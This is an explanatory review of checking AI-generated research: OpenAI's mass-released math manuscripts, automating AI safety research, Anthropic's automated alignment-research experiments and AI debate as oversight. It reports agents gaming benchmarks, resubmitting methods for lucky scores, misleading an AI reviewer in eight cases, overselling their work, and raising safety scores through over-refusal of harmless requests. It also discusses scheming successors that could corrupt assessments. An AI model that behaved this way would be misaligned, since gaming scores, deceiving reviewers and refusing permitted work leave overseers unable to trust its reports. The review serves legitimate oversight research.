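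Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop and which no computer can solve in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and mathematicians resolve ordinary ambiguities in papers every day.

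The mismatch matters because mathematicians rarely need only the final theorem. They also borrow lemmas and techniques, and a researcher who borrows the paper's version of the lemma relies on a step that no computer has checked.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came out of an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average cost of a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The repository includes Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, and later news reports agree. That leaves two groups that need different kinds of checking:

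| | Main result proved in Lean | Main result not proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Families of results (42% and 58% of 372) | about 156 | about 216 |
| What could make the claim false | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | Any faulty step in the argument, or in a paper it relies on |
| What a mathematician has to check | The statement and its definitions | The whole manuscript |

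OpenAI has warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. The error rate is probably higher among these results than in the collection as a whole, since attempts to formalise faulty proofs tend to fail. But a missing Lean proof is only weak evidence against a result, because some fields depend on theories that Mathlib doesn't yet cover, and OpenAI has promised more formalisations as it obtains them.

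The number of attempts matters more for the second group. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. A screening process that catches 98% of the wrong proofs lets 74 through, so about a fifth of the 374 published results are wrong. If it catches 90%, the wrong results outnumber the right ones. Only the 4,000 is a real figure, and the model may have given up on most of the problems it didn't solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean rejects wrong proofs however many attempts a model makes.

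### What mathematicians have confirmed and refuted

The first refutation came within a day of release, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal for research at this level, and human papers do often need them.

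A mistake in one of a model's papers can undermine other papers that build on it. The release includes a claimed answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results in the same release, which mathematicians had not confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a 73% chance that all three were right.

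The best-supported major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region whose width shrinks towards zero. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

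Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of this theorem is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a misstatement. Somebody outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. An expert can accept the theorem after reading those nine lines, although it may take months to understand why it is true. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements across the release match the original problems. That is much less work than refereeing the papers, but someone still has to do it about 156 times.

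There has been far less progress on the unformalised results. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, counted 719 manuscripts still online at the end of October. In late November Infobae still listed only the three withdrawals and some corrections to papers whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

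The small number of withdrawals after seven weeks is weak evidence that the papers are correct, because many have probably had no careful reader. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. As a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Without an expert's verdict on that result, the reply is as hard to assess as the proof. Not all the papers are so bad. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that those he looked at cited other authors better.

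Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that GPT-6 Astra had found, according to Bañuelos. OpenAI then published its own proof of the same conjecture, and Kogler posted his four hours later. At that rate of 20 days' expert work per result, the 216 unformalised families would take about 4,300 days, or two months for 100 mathematicians. A field could manage that, but the 100 would need to be the right specialists, and the next release might arrive before they finished.

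OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's output on two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists is considering what to do with the proof and, according to Hindustan Times, has said it would like to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. This is more cautious than publishing at once, but other specialists can't look for mistakes until the proof is released.

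### Whether a correct result is new or important

Lean can't check whether a theorem is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explained that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Finding them was useful, but OpenAI staff had presented them as new.

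A subtler version of this problem arose in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. The company had written that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper citation. The Lean proofs had no bearing on this dispute. Specialists who knew the recent literature needed several days of reading to work out what the model had contributed.

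Lean also can't show how a proof was produced. OpenAI told Scientific American that it obtained nearly all of the October papers by giving a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. A company deciding whether to buy the model would want to know how much human help and computing power a proof took, and even a flawless proof doesn't show that.

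Importance is even harder to judge, because it depends on what mathematicians go on to do with a result. Leech and colleagues report that the release contains claimed solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but the ranking reflects AI systems' judgements of importance. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. If it did, a count of solved problems partly measures the model's skill at choosing questions it can answer. OpenAI turned to open problems after its models exhausted its existing mathematics tests, and it uses the count to measure progress, much as it used the thumbs-up rate for ChatGPT.

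More than 20 Fields medallists signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which over 8,000 people have since endorsed. They fear that mass-producing true and false statements without human understanding will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, has seen amateurs use his method to get AI results that they don't understand. They could use Lean to check whether the results were true, but they would need someone like Lamzouri to explain what they had found.

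## Using AI for AI safety research when the results are hard to judge

Lean can check a proof about prime numbers, but no program can check the claim that a new AI system is safe to release. People have to run experiments on the system, decide what the results imply for situations they haven't tried, and judge whether it is safe overall. Few people do this work. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 researchers thought seriously and full-time about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many did in 2025. AI companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones, and they expect to hand much of the safety research over to AI too.

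In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that this plan could lead a company to release a dangerous system it sincerely believed was safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research were scheming.

### How each AI generation would assess the next

Under the plan, many copies of the current AI system, Agent N, work with human researchers on alignment, which means getting its successor, Agent N+1, to pursue what people intend. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People have to establish for themselves that the first agent is not scheming. After that, they hope each agent is close enough to its successor in ability to do the research its successor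 requires.

The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because the research finds no solution and everyone knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and look at a third, in which the assessment is convincing but wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. A safety assessment depends on tasks that people cannot supervise reliably.
2. Agents trained on human judgement will make mistakes on those tasks, especially mistakes that human reviewers miss.
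3. Reviewers are more likely to miss these mistakes than the mistakes in research by humans.
4. Trial and error cannot be relied on to correct them, because the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether it was done correctly. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although a rule for this is hard to write down. The worrying tasks are *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

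Safety assessments include at least two tasks whose results are hard to judge. The first is measuring how dangerous a powerful system is. Researchers cannot put the system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and probes of a model's internal activations, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. The second is combining many such results into one probability. Research on making systems more capable has fewer of these problems because researchers can usually train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up.

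Crisp tasks can also contain fuzzy choices. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the scenarios, how to interpret the responses and what to put in the report. The person who weighs the report depends on those decisions. At first, humans would choose the goals and write the assessments. Later, agents would propose the measures and write the assessments, and humans would review them as a funder reviews the results of a grant.

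Bowkis and colleagues define hard-to-supervise tasks as those that humans judge badly, so human review of them is unreliable by definition. The argument depends on how many of these tasks a real assessment relies on, which they do not measure. Many of the tasks in a particular assessment may be easier to judge.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human safety research contains mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may miss more of the mistakes in AI-generated research.

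Optimisation pressure has the most evidence behind it. Training a model on reviewers' approval leaves the errors they miss, as in the earlier programming experiment. Human scientists also want approval, but they are not adjusted after each of a vast number of ratings.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, and a reviewer may not know the clues are there. This reason is weaker than the first, because a strange mistake can also be conspicuous, and a second AI system may easily recognise it.

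Third, agents can produce far more research than people, which pressures reviewers to read quickly. The software company whose pull requests tripled had a similar problem. Fourth, copies of one model share the same weights and training data, so their errors are likely to coincide more than those of separate human teams. Finally, a solution for a system much more capable than people might rely on concepts that no human could follow, however much time they had.

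Agents may eventually invent the measures of success as well as improve scores on them. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that optimises for it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that AI-generated research could contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research, and nobody has measured whether it does.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Suppose that ten studies each test whether a new model is safe. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.45. Before seeing any results, the assessor thinks the two possibilities equally likely. (All these numbers are invented.)

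If the studies are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe, because 0.9 is twice 0.45. Ten passes multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten studies rely on a false assumption, in which case every model passes every study. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. The calculation becomes

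P(ten passes | safe) = 0.8 · 0.9¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.479

P(ten passes | unsafe) = 0.8 · 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 0.200

P(unsafe | ten passes) = 0.200 / (0.479 + 0.200) ≈ 29%

An assessor who overlooks the shared assumption would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of about 300. More studies of the same kind would not help:

| Studies, all passed | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, with a 20% risk of a false shared assumption |
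|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 29% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 40% |

The chance in the last column starts to rise again because even a safe model should fail about one study in ten, so a long run of passes suggests that any model would pass these studies. After ten passes, the probability that the shared assumption is false has risen from 20% to 59%. In this example, nine passes and one failure would be much more reassuring, because the failure would prove that the assumption holds. The chance that the model is unsafe would then be about 1%. But a company that wants to release the model would probably rather present ten passes.

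Checking the assumption is much more useful than running an eleventh study. If further work cut the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, a model that passed all ten studies would have a 5% chance of being unsafe.

Real assessors don't know the 20%, and they may not know which studies share an assumption. The connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once. An agent could simplify the calculation by picking out a few key papers, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and from safety engineering, where people map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

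### Why trial and error is a poor corrector here

Scientists have often made bad collective judgements and recovered. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Physics corrects its mistakes better than psychology does because its hypotheses are easier to test.

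In safety research, releasing the system is the experiment that would expose an overconfident assessment of it. A physicist who believed in the aether for another ten years did little damage, but a company that wrongly trusted a powerful scheming system might not get a chance to correct its mistake.

But the first systems that a company wrongly trusts may be too weak to do irreversible harm, so their failures would serve as warnings. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to write their intentions in their reasoning. They answer that people can reliably test their methods only on systems weaker than themselves, and the methods may stop working on stronger ones. How far a warning from a weak system applies to a strong one is another fuzzy judgement. Their answer is more persuasive if abilities jump between generations,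 because gradual growth would give people more chances to see a method start to fail.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Optimists can point to experiments in which AI agents have made progress on safety problems where results can be scored. Anthropic's models already help develop their successors, and in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) the company asked whether they could also speed up alignment research. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it, which resembles humans supervising a system smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

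Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 after five days, for about $18,000. Two of the human authors had scored 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. However, when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. The agents also found shortcuts the team had not foreseen. On math problems, for instance, they discovered that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without solving the supervision problem.

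In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and shared the results.

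Each problem had between three and five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops sharply when a method does poorly on even one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

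According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems, with a limit of eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human's idea did not improve their results.

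The agents could test and revise their ideas about 150 times per problem, while the human researchers could not test or revise theirs. The study therefore compares a first draft with the best of 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the top method would look about 10 points better than it was. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so the results support using them to try many ideas that people then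 refine.

### Whether the score measured the failure or a proxy

When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, they improved little else. In one run, a team tried to stop a model from following hidden instructions and closed 71% of the gap on its benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three teams working on *jailbreaks* (prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests) had similar results.

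Using several benchmarks at once produced a more genuine change. For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the result. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every problem.

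These checks are informative but stay close to the training target, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the seen ones. A model that lies under pressure has a different problem from one that lies because someone tells it to, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. The results are therefore good evidence that the agents reduced particular kinds of deception, but weaker evidence that they made a model honest.

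Above a certain point, a higher score may not have meant a safer model. For two problems, the researchers audited four methods from different places in the agents' ranking. The audit scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Following hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
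| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the gain came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. On deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than a mid-ranked one, although the agents had worked for hours to outrank it. This looks like the start of over-optimisation, but Chen and colleagues point out that four methods on two problems are too few to distinguish it from slow, steady improvement or a limit on how safe such small models can become.

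The easiest way to get a better safety score is to refuse more requests. In a separate week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring method closed roughly twice as much of the gap as the winning method, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that run, 69 failed this test, which worked because somebody had anticipated the problem. The check on general abilities was looser and reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. In the main experiments, all ten winning methods made their models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points.

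Some agents also cheated. A monitor, again Claude Opus 4.8, flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most were attempts to resubmit an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight cases the agent misled the AI reviewer that approved the training plans. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation itself.

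*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an earlier version of the study, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version dropped "reliably" from the title and describes the judges as benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance. The new wording is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks, inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each one. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument and say that their own results may not extend to open-ended research. The study shows that agents can do the easily scored part of safety research well, but people still did the work that required judgment.

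A smaller experiment came closer to the plan in which each AI generation works on the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This data closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The comparison favours Sonnet because it had tried more than 50 solutions against the same measure. An audit with a tool that Sonnet had not optimised for would be a stronger test.

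### Trusting the researcher when nobody can check the research

Leike is optimistic about a less ambitious goal than aligning a superhuman system directly. According to Transformer, he thinks people first need to build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He calls this a "much easier" problem and says that models have become better aligned with each generation. But in January he acknowledged that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman.

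Leike's goal reduces the problem, because a model at human level is less likely to use arguments that no human can follow. But its training may still have made its errors persuasive, and people have to decide whether to trust it on work they can't reliably judge.

Joe Carlsmith, who works on the principles that guide Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial. He also sees a circular problem. AI systems capable and powerful enough to help substantially could also disempower humanity, so people must solve a substantial part of the alignment problem before they can safely use them. This doesn't necessarily rule out automation, since helping with well-defined tasks requires less trust than controlling the whole research programme. But someone has to judge when the systems are trustworthy enough for the next step.

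Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out conditions for taking the final step, in which AI systems do almost all the safety work and make the strategic decisions. They must meet these conditions:

- They are not scheming, and they remain under the authority of some group of humans.
- They faithfully pursue people's interests on long, open-ended work that nobody can check.
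- Their judgement is competitive with that of top human experts, including on strategy and on confusing questions where feedback is poor.
- They stay this way through the equivalent of decades of human work.
- They can deal in time with dangers from outside, such as rival AI projects.

The post recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. It assumes people are rushed and can't get more time, and describes the risks of deferring under those conditions as huge. More time for safety work would be much better.

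The systems would not have to be perfect at first. The post describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation makes its successors more trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues worry that errors will instead pass from one generation to the next. Suppose a company assesses ten generations in turn and has a 3% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned system in the first assessment. That one approval would be enough to ruin the later assessments, because the misaligned system would help write them.

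| Chance of a wrong approval | Chance of at least one in ten generations |
|---|---|
| Halves with each generation | 6% |
| Stays at 3% | 26% |
| Grows by a quarter with each generation | 66% |

The Redwood post tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the first systems are good enough and have about a month's lead over outside dangers. This is a guess about the first row of the table, and the post says it is unclear how the basin works or how hard it is to reach. The effort needed to keep systems trustworthy could be negligible or ten times the effort needed to make them more capable.

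Redwood Research would first rule out scheming and other reasons why tests might mislead, then test the systems by observing their behaviour. But the tests would have to show that good behaviour on work people can check carries over to work they can't. Bowkis and colleagues regard this transfer as an unsolved problem. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn their flaws, and people who can't recognise a good new test won't notice.

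If safety research isn't automated and AI progress speeds up, human researchers may have to approve systems in a hurry, with far less evidence than automated researchers could provide. Ryan Greenblatt, who found that current agents oversell their work, told Transformer that in that case "you don't have better options". This concern is as much a reason to slow down as to automate, and which of the two is feasible is a political question as well as a technical one.

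Part of the disagreement can be tested by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the records of completed research projects that are too recent to be in their training data, then comparing the agents' conclusions with what the human researchers found. If the projects included some with convincing early results that turned out to be wrong, researchers could measure how often agents and their human reviewers accept false results in safety research. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for deciding whether a model is fit to do safety research on its own, and no agreed standard for what would be good enough.

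## Debate, AI critics and audits for judges who know less than the AI

Plans to hand hard-to-check work to AI, including safety research, rely on people being able to check the results with far less effort than producing them would take. Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended this idea in December 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most fields, so people could leave most of the safety research to AI systems and concentrate on judging it.

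### Whether checking is easier than producing

Some problems are almost certainly harder to solve than to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Computer scientists call the class of problems with quickly checkable solutions NP, and most believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

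Leike's other examples are less formal. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and companies assess their employees in a fraction of the time the work takes. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which sent some papers to two separate committees. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, and the committees agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time. But they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Two committees may also agree because the same things impress them, whether or not the paper is right.

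Leike himself lists exceptions, where checking something can be harder than producing it. Buyers can't tell whether a food supplement contains what its label claims, and the market is full of bad ones. It is easier to write your own signature than to authenticate someone else's. If you can't run a program because you suspect it is malicious, rewriting it may be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

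John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gave a counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no general method can check whether any given program will, which is the halting problem described earlier. He thinks people believe checking is easy because they mostly delegate work that is easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that he and Christiano disagree about whether people can delegate work to AI at all because they disagree about how easy checking is.

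In the comments under the first post, one commenter argued that a reviewer can send back any program that is too hard to follow and ask for a plainer one. Wentworth answered that this fails against someone who is looking for work that will fool the reviewer. (Training on approval can also produce such work, even if nobody intends it.) The same commenter then pointed out that finding a security hole is very hard, but confirming one that someone else has found is usually easy. Leike says the same of bugs in general in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*.

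Checking an alleged flaw is usually much easier than establishing that there are no flaws. If a second AI system searches for flaws, people only have to judge what it finds. But another commenter objected that a reviewer could fix one reported flaw after another without ever learning whether any remain. When the reports stop, either the work is sound or the second system can't find the flaws that are left.

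### How a debate is supposed to favour the truth

*Scalable oversight* means methods that help people judge the work of systems that know more than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of the best known, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems, both trained to win, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Debate relies on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

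*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate could work for code review. One AI system, the author, writes a large change to a program. Another, the reviewer, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a code library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

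Each exchange narrows the dispute, so a short debate can settle a very long argument. Suppose one system claims to know the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. It states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains the mistake. They keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

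This works because the honest opponent can do the calculation and knows where the error is. In an argument about a drug or a safety claim, the opponent may know only that the conclusion is false. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 plausible claims, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest opponent has to challenge one of them, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will find the challenged claim sound.

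Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's job so that he doesn't have to find the flaw. The *prover*, Alice, breaks her argument into claims, and the *estimator*, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then has to choose one of these probabilities, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that answer in the next round. In the example, Bob could give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. Alice can't save the argument by challenging a probability, because she doesn't know which one is wrong either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using not much more computation than she does.

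Bob's method also defeats some sound arguments. If all 100 claims are true but Bob is slightly unsure of each, he still gives the conclusion a probability of only 37%. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion holds up under small changes in the probabilities, a property the paper calls *stability*. An argument based on a hundred separate tests of a program is stable if its conclusion needs only most of the tests to be reliable. If a true conclusion has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safe way to fail.

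The proof is about idealised players, and real training may not produce their strategies. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, warn in their paper on automated safety research that debate does not yet have a good way to handle pieces of evidence that share an assumption.

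### Khan's experiment with a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early success. The experiment used QuALITY, the same set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. Two AI debaters could read the passage and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the question and the debate. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, whereas the more persuasive model in Wen and colleagues' experiment misled people. The results may differ because Khan's debaters faced an opponent and judges could see which quotations were genuine.

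Some of this gain came from the debaters quoting a text that the judge could not read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks in experiments where the judge can see the passage. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when nothing was hidden from the judges, those who saw a debate did not consistently do better than those who answered the question on their own. A manager who has not read the files behind an AI system's report is in the position of Khan's judges, but for one who has the files and doesn't understand them, the results with nothing hidden are a better guide.

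### People as judges of unfamiliar questions

More recent experiments have tested debate on questions about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, after they read a debate. It fell by 1.3 points when a single AI system argued for one answer instead, a setup researchers call *consultancy*.

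In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

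After the debates, the number of judges who answered correctly rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. The debates corrected false beliefs, but judges still got more than four claims in ten wrong. Guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about one time in eleven, so this part of the experiment doesn't establish that the judges ended up better than guessing. Combining several judges' verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted votes by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

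The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Those who were at least 85% sure after the debate made up only 28% of the total, but they were right 75% of the time. A company could accept verdicts from confident judges and send the rest to an expert, if it had one.

Exposing a misleading argument helps only if the judge recognises that it has been exposed. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories with known solutions and decided who was guilty. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The style raised that side's share of verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30% of participants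 could identify which side used it, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%).

Liu and colleagues told the debaters which styles to use and kept only those manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. The study shows that people are vulnerable to such manipulation, but does not measure how often training would lead debaters to exploit this. It also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may have arisen because two of the stories were easier.

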